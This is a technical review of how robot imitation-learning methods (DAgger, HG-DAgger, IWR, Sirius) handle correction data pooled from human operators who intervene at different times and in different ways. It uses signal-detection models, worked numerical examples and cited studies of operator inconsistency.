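# Pooling robot correction data from operators who intervene differently

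## How human corrections become robot training data

Many robots now learn tasks by imitating people. Engineers train a control program on recordings of people controlling a robot, then run the robot while a person watches, ready to take over when something goes wrong. Recordings of these corrections help train the next version of the program. Operators can correct the same error in different ways. For example, when a robot arm reaching for a cup drifts two centimetres to the left, one operator might immediately nudge the gripper back into line and let go. Another, who has seen the arm recover from larger errors, might wait until a finger touches the rim, then lift the arm clear and start the reach again. Both corrections work, but they produce very different recordings, and a laboratory that merges the recordings trains one robot on both.

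A robot's policy is the program that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Today the policy is often a vision-language-action model, a network first trained on images and text from the web. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes such a model as taking in camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and putting out a short chunk of future actions. An operator is a person who supervises the robot and can take control of it. A demonstration is a recording of an operator carrying out a whole task. A correction is a stretch of an episode in which the operator has taken control from the policy, and the takeover is the moment the correction begins.

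### From imitation to takeover

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which treats recorded human actions as the right answers. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce the squared difference ‖π(s) − a‖² between its action in each recorded situation s and the human's action a, averaged over the dataset. Good operators reach for a cup cleanly, so their demonstrations rarely show the gripper two centimetres off course. When the policy runs, a small error can therefore take the robot into a situation the data do not cover, where its next action is close to a guess and likely to make the error worse.

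*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, it can lose up to T²ε more steps than the expert over a task of T steps. The policy has about T chances to make a first error, each with probability ε, and can lose up to T steps after it. For a 30-second task with 20 actions per second, T is 600, and an error rate of one in a thousand allows a loss of up to 360 steps, compared with 0.6 if errors did not compound. This is a worst case, although some problems reach it, and the action chunks of current models reduce the compounding.

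DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the remedy that Ross and his co-authors proposed, collects human labels in the situations the policy actually reaches. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to copy the demonstrations. Then the policy runs, mistakes included, and the expert labels every situation it visited with the action he or she would have taken. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, including the new labels, and the cycle repeats. The policy's shortfall relative to the expert now grows with uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error rate in the policy's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert acts from then on. u is small when the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, but it approaches T when one mistake ruins the episode, and the advantage then disappears. The analysis also assumes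 a single expert, with one answer for each situation.

People are poorly suited to DAgger. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that an operator would have to relabel 600 situations for each run of a 30-second task, estimating every action after the fact. DAgger can also share control during the run, using a weighted random choice at each time step to send either the human's action or the robot's to the motors. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues objected in *HG-DAgger* (2019) that people steer by feeling the response to what they do. If the random switching keeps interrupting their control, the machine seems to lag and they overcorrect, which spoils the labels.

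Their change was to give the switch to the human. The policy runs until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe region; the operator takes over, brings the robot back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. The policy that the robot executes is

π(s) = G(s) · π_H(s) + (1 − G(s)) · π_R(s)

where π_H is the human's action, π_R is the robot's, and G is 1 when the human is in control and 0 otherwise. Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles, where the driver took over by turning the wheel and gave control back with a button. Over 5,000 samples of test driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the policy trained with human gating did neither. They caution that so little driving carries limited statistical weight.

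Both human terms in this formula are specific to one person, which matters when data from several people are merged. G determines which situations get a human label, and π_H determines what the label is. Kelly and colleagues define G by a "permitted set" of situations that the expert regards as safe, and a second expert may well draw the boundary of that set elsewhere. Their automatic risk measure also depends on this boundary, because it sets its alarm threshold from how uncertain the policy was when the human intervened.

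### Three uses of the log

A supervised episode produces a log that alternates between stretches of robot and human control. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, recommends keeping every stretch, along with what triggered each takeover, the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of this. At every time step, it records the observation, both actions and a label marking the step as part of a demonstration, a correction, autonomous running or the 15 frames before a takeover, but none of these fields identifies the operator.

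HG-DAgger keeps only the corrections and adds them to the initial demonstrations. In the cup episode, the first operator contributes a brief sideways nudge close to the normal path, and the second contributes a longer lift and retry that begins at the rim. HG-DAgger discards the drift itself, so the policy never learns to copy it, but it also discards the stretches where the robot did well. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that without those stretches, the retrained policy can behave quite differently from its predecessor and make a new set of mistakes.

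Their own rule, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps both parts and samples them equally. Each training step draws as many human-controlled moments (s_I, a_I) as robot-controlled ones (s_R, a_R) and minimises

‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

Equal sampling gives the human steps and the robot steps the same total weight, so if the log holds 9,000 robot steps and 1,000 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. The reasoning is that operators tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as the moment of insertion, where only a precise sequence of actions works. The corrections teach the policy to get through these bottlenecks, while the robot's own steps preserve the rest of its behaviour. On a simulated threading task with one operator, equal sampling reached 87.3% success, against 75.3% for training on corrections only and 74.7% for training on the same kind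 of log without balancing. It also reached 87.3% on the log gathered by the corrections-only method, so the gain came more from how the data were used than from the data themselves. A second test used three operators.

Under equal sampling, any robot step that the operator doesn't interrupt becomes an action to imitate, so the training data depends on how long each operator waits before intervening. If an operator lets the gripper drift as far as the rim, the robot is trained to imitate that drift.

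The remaining use of the log deals with this by treating a takeover as a sign that the robot's preceding action was bad. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the human leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is "good enough" and steps in as soon as it is not. The method learns a score for how bad each action is in each situation. Uninterrupted robot steps must score below a threshold, the last steps before a takeover must score above it, and in a correction the human's action must score lower than any alternative. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that achieves a similar result by weighting the training data. Corrections receive half of the total weight, demonstrations are weighted by their share of the data, and the 15 robot actions before each takeover receive no weight. *RLIF*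 (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover as a penalty in reinforcement learning, on the grounds that a mistake is easier to detect than to correct well.

Fifteen actions take about two seconds, the average reaction time that Liu and colleagues observed in their own operator. A window of that length may discard good motion if the operator takes over at the first sign of drift. If an operator watches the drift for five seconds before acting, most of the mistake stays in the training set as ordinary robot behaviour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each of their tasks had a single operator, and that the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk.

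### What present systems still use

Today's much larger policies still learn from corrections through much the same algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning, or behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained model, remains the default way to adapt a policy to a robot or task, according to Kadam and Parsa. Ai and colleagues used HG-DAgger's rule on eight tasks in simulation and on real robots. With 100 corrected episodes per task, gathered over four rounds of retraining, average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%. That was 35.6 percentage points more than 100 additional demonstrations achieved.

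They also compared rules on two simulated tasks. In the first, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, a policy trained only on corrections scored 90.0%, one trained on all the data 88.0%, and one trained with the Sirius weighting 71.6%. In the second, moving strawberries, the scores were 92.8%, 10.8% and 78.8% respectively. The researchers attributed the all-data policy's low score on the second task to its copying the robot's own poor behaviour. A human chose when to take over and when to let the robot resume, but a motion planner produced the corrections, so human clumsiness did not affect them. The comparison did not include IWR's equal sampling, so it does not overturn the 2020 result.

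In *π∗0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence keep more of the log, training a policy on demonstrations, autonomous running and corrections together. A second network estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and the policy receives that estimate as an extra input. The system skips the estimate for corrections and marks them all as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but concede that even experts cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to a humanoid robot for shops, also marks every correction as good. *ROVE* (2026), also on humanoids, instead treats corrections as a mixture of good and bad.

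Newer interfaces also let the human and the policy share control. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a system for two-handed manipulation, the operator can either take over fully or make small adjustments while the policy keeps controlling the robot. During these adjustments, G is no longer simply 0 or 1, and the recorded "human" action comes partly from the policy.

### Four ways in which operators differ

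Two operators who supervise the same policy can differ in when they take over, which strategy they follow, how skilfully they correct, and when they hand control back. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives the operator's job to a software agent and similarly divides intervention into timing, corrective action and the return of control. For human operators, it helps to split corrective action further into strategy and skill, since two people can follow different strategies equally well.

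When a person takes over depends on their intervention threshold, the level of perceived risk or lack of progress at which they step in. Cautious operators have low thresholds and take over early, while permissive operators take over late or not at all. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), where people redirected a robot by placing waypoints, novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Early takeovers lower the risk of damage and yield labels near the normal path, whereas late ones show how to recover from more serious trouble. Takeovers can become rarer because the policy has improved or because a more permissive person is on shift, so a drop in their number is not enough to show progress. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase.

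Strategy is the choice among sound ways of doing the task. For example, one operator may steer the arm to the left of a bottle and another to the right, and both routes reach the cup. Corrections can also differ in purpose. After a bad approach, one operator may pull the arm away to prevent damage, while another may finish the grasp. Both responses are legitimate, but they teach the policy different things, and an unlabelled log does not distinguish them.

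*AutoIntervene* (2026), a system that automates the switching, calibrates one criterion for taking control from the policy and another for returning it. Human operators have no such fixed criteria, so they hand control back at different points. If an operator lets go as soon as the gripper is aligned, the correction contains only the difficult moment. If they carry on until the cup is on the shelf, it also contains a lot of motion that the policy could already manage. IWR fills half of every training batch with corrections, however long they are, so this extra motion dilutes the difficult moments that the method is meant to emphasise.

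Among the ways operators differ, only skill is plainly a matter of quality. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised three simulated tasks, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by expected future reward. The waypoint study found that, separately from differences in timing, experts guided the robot away from the point of failure and placed their waypoints consistently, while less experienced operators often misplaced them and sent the robot on detours. Skill and timing can still be hard to tell apart in a log. A permissive operator takes over when the gripper is already against the rim, which is a harder position to recover from, so an expert who waits may leave rougher-looking corrections than a novice who intervenes sooner.

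## What a policy learns in theory from merged corrections

A policy trained on two operators' corrections can learn only from the merged recordings, and what they contain depends on when each operator took over. A simple model of the takeover can therefore predict much of what the policy will learn before anyone trains a robot. The closest published theorems concern full demonstrations or single labelled decisions, so applying them to corrections takes some care.

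### A threshold model of takeovers

Suppose that operator i takes over when the risk they perceive exceeds a personal threshold c_i. Perception is noisy, so the same situation sometimes looks harmless and sometimes alarming. In signal detection theory, a psychological framework for how people detect faint signals, perceived risk is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on 0 when the robot is safe, and the same curve centred on d′_i when it is in danger. The distance d′_i is the operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell danger from safety. The operator then takes over in a share H = Φ(d′_i − c_i) of dangerous moments and a share F = Φ(−c_i) of safe ones, where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y.

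Anyone who knows both rates can recover both quantities. With z as the inverse of Φ, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

k = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here k, the criterion, is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves. Three invented operators show what the formulas separate:

| Operator | Takes over when in danger | Takes over when safe | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion k |
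|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Permissive | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | +0.56 |
| Unperceptive | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

The cautious and permissive operators are equally good at recognising danger and differ only in how much risk they accept. The unperceptive operator interrupts as many safe moments as the cautious one and misses as much danger as the permissive one. (Signal detection theorists call a positive criterion "conservative", meaning slow to act, so their conservative observer is the permissive operator here.)

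If one operator takes over in 80% of visits to a dangerous state and another in 10%, the second may have a higher threshold for intervening or may not notice the danger. A log of takeovers is rarely enough to tell which. That also requires the operators' false-alarm rates, meaning how often they take over when the robot is safe, and so an independent record of which moments were safe.

Two operators can also have different thresholds without either being wrong. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold depends on how common danger is, on the operator's sensitivity (d′), and on how good or bad each outcome is. Consider an operator with d′ = 2 whose robot is in danger 5% of the time. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a needless takeover, the operator does best by taking over in 75% of dangerous moments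 and 9% of safe ones. If the robot is handling glassware and a missed danger is a hundred times as bad, the best rates are 97% and 43%.

Roboticists have written similar models. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from the action a that the human would take in state s, and set the probability of a takeover at

Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

where Q is the long-run value of an action and the expectation E runs over the actions a′ that the human expects from the robot. The constant c reflects the effort of intervening. Because people must decide before they see the robot's next action, two operators with the same c can still take over at different times if one of them trusts the robot more. Luo and colleagues use a simpler rule in simulation: the operator takes over with a fixed probability, such as 95%, whenever the robot's action is worse than the expert's by more than a margin δ.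 They allow the operator's judgement to be better than his or her control of the robot.

Under these rules, a takeover depends only on the present moment. *Q-OIL* found that real takeovers also depend on whether the robot has recently made progress, and *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models them as a random function of the whole interaction so far. The threshold model omits this history, but it is enough to show how timing affects the training data.

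### Why merging produces an average

Let n_i(s) be the number of actions that operator i contributes to the training set in state s, and let ā_i(s) be their mean. Behaviour cloning with squared loss chooses π(s) to minimise the sum of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all of these actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(s) = Σ_i n_i(s) ā_i(s) / Σ_i n_i(s)

In state s, the policy learns a weighted average of the operators' mean actions, where operator i's weight is proportional to n_i(s), the number of samples i recorded in s. This assumes that the network can fit the data in s without fitting other states less well, and that nothing in the observation reveals which operator was on duty. When training uses only corrections, n_i(s) is the number of times the robot reached s under i's supervision, multiplied by the share of those visits in which i took over. An operator's weight therefore depends on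 their threshold for intervening, but the formula doesn't account for their skill.

As an example, suppose that two operators each see the same state 100 times, with the robot moving towards a cup at 10 cm/s. The cautious operator takes over 80 times and slows to 2 cm/s. The permissive operator takes over 10 times and slows to 4 cm/s. The speed that the policy learns depends on which steps the engineers keep:

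| Training data | Cautious operator only | Permissive operator only | Both merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 2.0 cm/s | 4.0 cm/s | 2.2 cm/s |
| All steps | 3.6 cm/s | 9.4 cm/s | 6.5 cm/s |
| Equal sampling of human and robot steps | 6.0 cm/s | 7.0 cm/s | 6.1 cm/s |

With corrections only, the merged speed is (80 × 2 + 10 × 4) / 90 = 2.2 cm/s. This is below the 3 cm/s midpoint between the two operators because the cautious one supplies eight of every nine labels. The dataset also omits the 110 of 200 visits in which an operator was content to let the robot continue at full speed.

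When the policy trains on all steps, those 110 visits count as examples of moving at 10 cm/s, and the merged speed is 6.5 cm/s, a speed that neither the operators nor the robot ever used. If the cup tips over at anything above 5 cm/s, the merged policy knocks it over, even though every correction in the dataset was slow enough. The merged speed also depends on how often each operator works. If the cautious operator works three times as many shifts as the permissive one, it falls to about 5 cm/s, although the robot and both operators behave as before.

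Equal sampling, the rule that Mandlekar and colleagues proposed, gives a speed of 6.1 cm/s if this state makes up the whole log. But the rule balances human and robot steps over the entire dataset, so the weight on corrections in this state depends on how often operators took over elsewhere. In a log with nine robot steps for every human step, the extra weight on corrections lowers the speed in this state to 3.2 cm/s.

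Averaging can make a policy steadier than the operators it learns from. If two operators both aim for 3 cm/s and miss in random directions, their errors tend to cancel. But averaging is harmful when the actions between two good ones are bad. For example, if one operator steers left of a bottle and the other steers right, the mean of their actions takes the arm into the bottle.

Merged data can be poor even when every contributor is competent. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) uses this to protect policies from being copied. A copier who cannot see which member of an ensemble produced each action learns Σ_i p(i | s) π_i(a | s), where p(i | s) is the probability that member i was acting in state s. Nobody has tested this mixture, because it does not exist until someone clones the data. A single policy that is not given the operator's identity cannot avoid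 losing information. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) proves that one cloned policy fits several demonstrators worse than a model that allows for their different expertise, unless they all behave identically.

### Policies that represent several modes

Many current policies learn a distribution of actions instead of a single best guess. Trained on all steps in the speed example, such a policy would ideally reproduce the frequencies in the data, choosing 10 cm/s 55% of the time, 2 cm/s 40% of the time and 4 cm/s 5% of the time. It draws only actions that somebody recorded, so it avoids steering into the bottle. However, the disagreement between the operators remains as variation in the policy's actions from one moment to the next.

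If the policy makes a fresh draw at every step and the situation stays much the same, consecutive draws differ 54% of the time. At ten steps per second, the arm would speed up and slow down several times a second. Its average speed would still be 6.5 cm/s, but the constant switching would jolt it. Switching between strategies can be worse, since an arm that starts left of the bottle and switches sides halfway may end up in front of it.

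The switching does not lower the average reward if the observation includes everything that affects what happens next and the policy exactly matches the action frequencies of the merged log. The policy then visits each state and takes each action there as often as the supervised robots did on average, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. Once the arm has moved to the left of the bottle, for example, nearly all the data come from operators who went left, so the policy continues on that side. Real observations are less complete. A single camera image does not show speed, and no sensor records what the operator intended to do next. The argument also requires training on every step of the log, so it does not apply to training on corrections only.

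An action may have worked only because of what the same operator did next. One operator may approach quickly and brake hard, while another approaches slowly and barely brakes. A quick approach followed by gentle braking ends in a collision. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats the unrecorded expert as a confounder, a hidden cause that distorts the relationships in the data, and proposes removing the distortion with a learned model of how the world responds to actions.

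Operators can introduce a second mode even when they agree with one another. *Q-OIL* gives the example of a robot that has learned to grasp an object from one side and a supervisor who corrects it towards a grasp from the other. Supervisors see only what the robot is doing, not its whole policy, so they may not realise that they are teaching an alternative.

Predicting several actions at once reduces the switching. If a policy that runs at ten steps per second draws a chunk of ten actions and executes them all, it chooses a mode once a second instead of ten times. All ten actions then follow one pattern, such as approaching from the left. But the robot reacts more slowly, because it finishes the chunk even if the cup moves, and it can still switch modes between chunks.

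Chunks also change what the policy learns about timing. When training uses all steps, a chunk that begins half a second before a takeover contains five fast robot actions followed by five slow human ones. Braking therefore starts at different points in the chunks from cautious and permissive operators. A policy that represents several modes samples either early or late braking, while one trained with squared loss averages the chunks, as it does single actions, and learns a gradual slowdown that neither operator performed. Predicting chunks makes the policy keep to a choice for longer, but doesn't determine which operator it follows.

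### Who records the dangerous states

The average depends on how often the robot reaches a state under each operator's supervision, which takeovers change. A cautious operator steps in early and prevents the robot from reaching the more severe states that usually follow. Recoveries from those states therefore come mainly from permissive operators.

Extending the speed example shows how strong this selection effect is. Suppose the robot never recovers by itself, so any uninterrupted approach gets worse, and both operators become more likely to take over as it does. The takeover rates at the two later stages are invented.

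| Stage | Cautious: reached | Cautious: takeovers | Permissive: reached | Permissive: takeovers | Share of corrections from permissive operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drift | 100 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 11% |
| Further drift | 20 | 19 | 90 | 45 | 70% |
| Contact with the rim | 1 | 1 | 45 | 40 | 98% |

The cautious operator supplies most of the data on mild problems, and the permissive operator supplies most of it on severe ones. A laboratory that used only the cautious operator would have a single example of recovering from contact. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) proposes that when a cloned policy is in a state outside its data, any action that leads back to a familiar state is better than a random one. The permissive operator's 40 recoveries include such actions. Merging the two operators' data can therefore add coverage in some states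 while creating conflict in others.

The extra coverage has drawbacks. In this example, the permissive operator allows 45 contacts with the rim and fails to rescue five of them. Corrections at the rim rarely conflict, but only because one person supplies nearly all of them, so the policy learns that person's bad habits with little to offset them.

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the trade-off with a simulated car trained by an artificial expert. The experiment tested five intervention thresholds separately, without merging the data. The most cautious expert kept the car out of the varied situations that would have sped up learning, and had to supply more corrections. The most permissive one almost never intervened, so the car received too little instruction. An intermediate threshold produced the lowest error for the least effort. Merged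 data from a cautious and a permissive operator would cover a wider range of states but also contain contradictory labels, so it would not necessarily work as well as data from one moderate operator.

Training on recoveries alone is not enough either. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained only on corrections can recover almost as well as the expert and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery. In their trial with a small physical car and one human expert, the policy trained only on corrections learned to avoid collisions but weaved from side to side, because its dataset consisted largely of sharp recovery manoeuvres. This matters for a pool with many late takeovers, because a larger share of its corrections are rescues.

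### Theorems on imitating unlike experts

The usual guarantees for behaviour cloning assume a single expert. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), for example, proves that a cloned policy approaches the expert's as the number of demonstrations grows, if they all come from one fixed policy. With several operators, such a result can guarantee at most that the cloned policy approaches a mixture of their policies, which may not be worth imitating.

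*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when an imitator can outperform all the experts it learned from. The paper assumes unlimited data and that a randomly chosen expert labels each input, so all experts face the same inputs equally often. A learner that matches the resulting distribution has an expected reward equal to the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. The imitator can outperform the best expert only if it sharpens its distribution, choosing likely actions more often than they occur in the data. In the extreme, it always takes the most common action, as in a majority vote, which corrects mistakes that only a few experts make. The researchers trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and with nearly complete sharpening it played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not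 surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in the data.

Majority voting works less well on a log of corrections. In the speed example, a fully sharpened policy trained on all steps always moves at 10 cm/s, because each step counts as a vote and 110 of the 200 are uninterrupted robot steps. The corrections then have no effect. Trained on corrections only, the policy always moves at 2 cm/s, because the cautious operator supplies the most steps. Sharpening is better suited to differences in strategy. If 60% of operators pass the bottle on the left, the policy always goes left, which does no harm.

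Because of the selection effect, the assumption that all experts face the same inputs fails for corrections. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop it. In their model, the weight g(i | x) of expert i varies with the input x, according to how often that expert produced data there. For two experts a and b with expected rewards r_a(x) and r_b(x), they prove that the imitator can outperform both only if

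E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where the expectation runs over the test inputs. In other words, each expert must tend to supply more of the data where that expert is better. The proof is short. Beating a requires E[g(b | x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x))] > 0, beating b requires the same with the letters exchanged, and adding the two gives the condition. It is necessary but not sufficient.

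The condition helps show when a cautious and a permissive operator complement each other. Suppose half of the test cases are first drifts and half are contacts with the rim. The cautious operator's corrections succeed 90% of the time on drifts but 50% of the time at the rim, where that operator has little practice. The permissive operator's succeed 80% of the time on both. With the shares in the table above, a policy that reproduces the merged corrections succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 70% for the cautious operator and 80% for the permissive one. Now suppose the cautious operator is better at both, succeeding 90% of the time on drifts and 80% at the rim, compared with 80% and 50% for the permissive operator. The merged policy then succeeds only 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the cautious operator, because the weaker operator supplies nearly all the data at the rim. Whether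 merging helps therefore depends on whether the operators who let the robot get into trouble are also good at correcting it from there.

Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with language models trained on invented facts from simulated experts. Accuracy rose as the experts wrote more about what they knew and less about what they did not. Corrections differ from this setting because each action affects the states that follow, whereas the theorem concerns scores on single answers. The theorem also assumes that the imitator reproduces the mixture. A policy that averages actions instead can do much worse than the formula suggests, as in the bottle example.

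Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization*, do cover sequences of actions. Their method, BC-Max, runs every available policy from each starting point, picks the run with the highest total reward and clones only that run. They compare the result with choosing the best of the original policies separately for each start. With high probability, the expected shortfall is at most on the order of

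εH + H² log(H|Π| / δ) / n

where H is the number of steps, n the number of starting points, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ the permitted probability that the bound fails. ε bounds the probability that the best learnable policy departs from the best run. They also show that no method can improve substantially on the dependence on H and n.

A log of corrections does not meet this theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a total reward for each run and an environment that responds deterministically to actions once the run has started. It also requires every policy to face the same starting state, whereas usually only one operator sees a given failure. Engineers could come closer in a simulator by restoring the moment before a takeover and asking several operators to correct it. Even then, the method would choose between whole runs. Marinov and colleagues use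 a two-step example to show that, when only total rewards are known, no method can reliably do better by combining one policy's first action with another's second. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a learner can combine a cautious operator's careful approach with a permissive operator's skilful rescue.

### Reading inaction as approval

A supervised robot spends most of its time under its own control, and several methods learn from the absence of intervention. Spencer and colleagues count uninterrupted robot steps as approved, with cost scores below a threshold B, and the last steps before a takeover as disapproved, with scores above B. With a single expert, the value of B is arbitrary because the method can shift all the scores together.

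Two operators with different thresholds approve of different things. In the speed example, suppose each takeover counts as a mark against moving at 10 cm/s and each uninterrupted visit counts as a mark in favour. The cautious operator gives 80 marks against and 20 in favour, and the permissive operator gives 10 against and 90 in favour. The merged marks are 110 to 90 in favour, so the speed is approved by simple majority even though the cautious operator objected to it four times out of five.

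The training objective that Spencer and colleagues actually use penalizes a score by its distance on the wrong side of B, so a score of exactly B incurs no penalty from either kind of mark. If the model can assign any score to the contested action, that score can settle on B whether the marks are split 110 to 90 or 199 to 1. The paper's guarantee still holds here, so repeated retraining finds a policy whose average penalty, in the situations the policy itself reaches, is close to the lowest achievable on the collected data. But a low penalty no longer means that the operators would approve. The paper leaves the case of several experts with different thresholds to future work.

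Some of this conflict is about when to intervene, not whether the robot was in trouble. In the table of drifts and contacts, the permissive operator let the robot pass the first drift 90 times but took over later in 85 of those cases. If the period of disapproval before each takeover reached back to the first drift, this operator would give 95 marks against the robot's speed there instead of 10, and the two operators would nearly agree. But the same long period would mark good motion as bad in the cautious operator's episodes, so its length would have to vary by operator, which would require a log of who was supervising. Lengthening the period would also be a mistake if the robot usually recovered by itself, because the permissive operator would then have been right not to intervene.

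The threshold model suggests a more principled adjustment. In the formula from Korkmaz and Bıyık, an operator with c = 0 intervenes 84% of the time when the human's action is worth one unit more than the robot's, and 50% of the time when they are equally good. Inaction by this operator cuts the odds that the robot's action was the worse one to about a third of their earlier value. For an operator with c = 2, the rates are 16% and 2%, and inaction reduces the odds by only a seventh. Inaction by a cautious operator, with a low c, is therefore much stronger evidence that the robot was doing well. Korkmaz and Bıyık use a single c, set in advance. A model fitted that way to merged data would give too much weight to a permissive operator's inaction and too little to a cautious one's.

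Other methods use only the negative half of the signal and train the policy to avoid interventions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses how many policies satisfy this objective. If a supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, only one policy avoids all interventions. If the supervisor tolerates some departures, many policies do, including some that never complete the task. In a simulated lunar landing where the supervisor stopped only fast descents near the ground, a policy trained purely to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. Adding a reward for staying close to the earlier policy produced successful landings.

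Pronovost and colleagues simulated one supervisor at a time, but their argument extends to two. A policy avoids all interventions only if neither operator would object to it. If such a policy exists, and the cautious operator would stop everything the permissive one would, the cautious operator alone determines which policies qualify. Learning to avoid interventions therefore favours the preferences of the most cautious operator in the pool, even when that operator takes over needlessly. Merging still weakens the signal. In the speed example, the average penalty for moving at 10 cm/s falls from 0.8 per visit with the cautious operator alone to 0.45 with both. When training weighs that penalty against finishing the task quickly or staying close to the earlier policy, the smaller penalty may not be enough to slow the robot down.

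## Measurements of when and how operators intervene

The examples so far gave each operator a fixed threshold, so the cautious one always took over more readily than the permissive one. A real operator can react differently to the same event on different occasions. If each operator supervises only a few episodes, this inconsistency can look like a difference between operators. Five studies observed people closely enough to give some idea of how inconsistent each person is and how much people differ from each other, but none trained a policy on several people's corrections together.

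| Study | People | What they did | What happened to their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | Marked takeover points in videos of robot failures | No corrections to merge |
| *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* | 27 | Redirected a simulated tunnel robot, once per run | No policy trained |
| *Q-OIL* | 8 | Corrected a simulated arm while it learned | Separate training runs for each person |
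| Ai and colleagues | 3 | Corrected a real arm hanging mugs | Separate policy for each person |
| Mandlekar and colleagues | 3 | Corrected a simulated arm making coffee | Separate dataset and policy for each person |

### How consistent one person is

Zhang and colleagues, who developed GAINS, collected 100 videos in which the vision-language-action model π0 failed at one of 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would have taken over. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

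These figures compare one person's repeated viewings of the same video, so they measure how inconsistent each operator was, not how much the two disagreed. The researchers conclude that timing also varies between operators, but they give no figure for the difference between their two.

Because both operators marked the same videos repeatedly, the study could have measured the difference between them. Suppose that each person's marks on a video scatter around that person's average with a standard deviation of 20 frames. Even if the two operators had the same threshold, one mark from each would typically differ by 28 frames (20 × √2). Averaging five marks per person reduces this to 13 frames for a single video, and averaging over 100 videos reduces it to 1.3 frames, provided the errors are independent. A steady gap of even five frames between the operators would then be detectable. In an ordinary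 log, each event happens once with one person on duty, so there are no repeated marks to average, and a gap of 28 frames between two operators' reactions to similar events may be chance.

At least 52% of the second operator's timing differences were longer than the 15 frames that Ai and colleagues label. When one person's timing varies this much, a fixed window before each takeover can miss the robot's mistake even if that person supplies all the corrections.

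Marking a video is easier than supervising a robot. The operators had no controls to reach for and no equipment to protect, and after the first viewing they could remember how the episode ended. Every video ended in failure, so the study does not provide the false-alarm rates needed to distinguish operators with a low threshold for intervening from those who are good at perceiving problems.

### How much people differ

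*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* gives a cleaner comparison between people. The 27 participants, staff and doctoral students at two Australian institutions, watched identical recordings of a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each run ended when the participant placed a waypoint, so the robot behaved identically for everyone until then. The researchers measured timing from when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds.

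Novices' tendency to intervene early was statistically significant in this group of 11 novices, 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, and their timing also varied less. But expertise accounts for only about 7% of the variation in timing in the published analysis of variance, while the choice of tunnel accounts for about 30%. Roughly 60% is variation among people with the same level of experience in the same tunnel. Some of that must be inconsistency within individuals, but each person intervened only once per tunnel, so the data cannot separate it from lasting differences between people.

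Even the 7% is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent, but each person supplied four of them, and someone who is patient in one tunnel is likely to be patient in the others.

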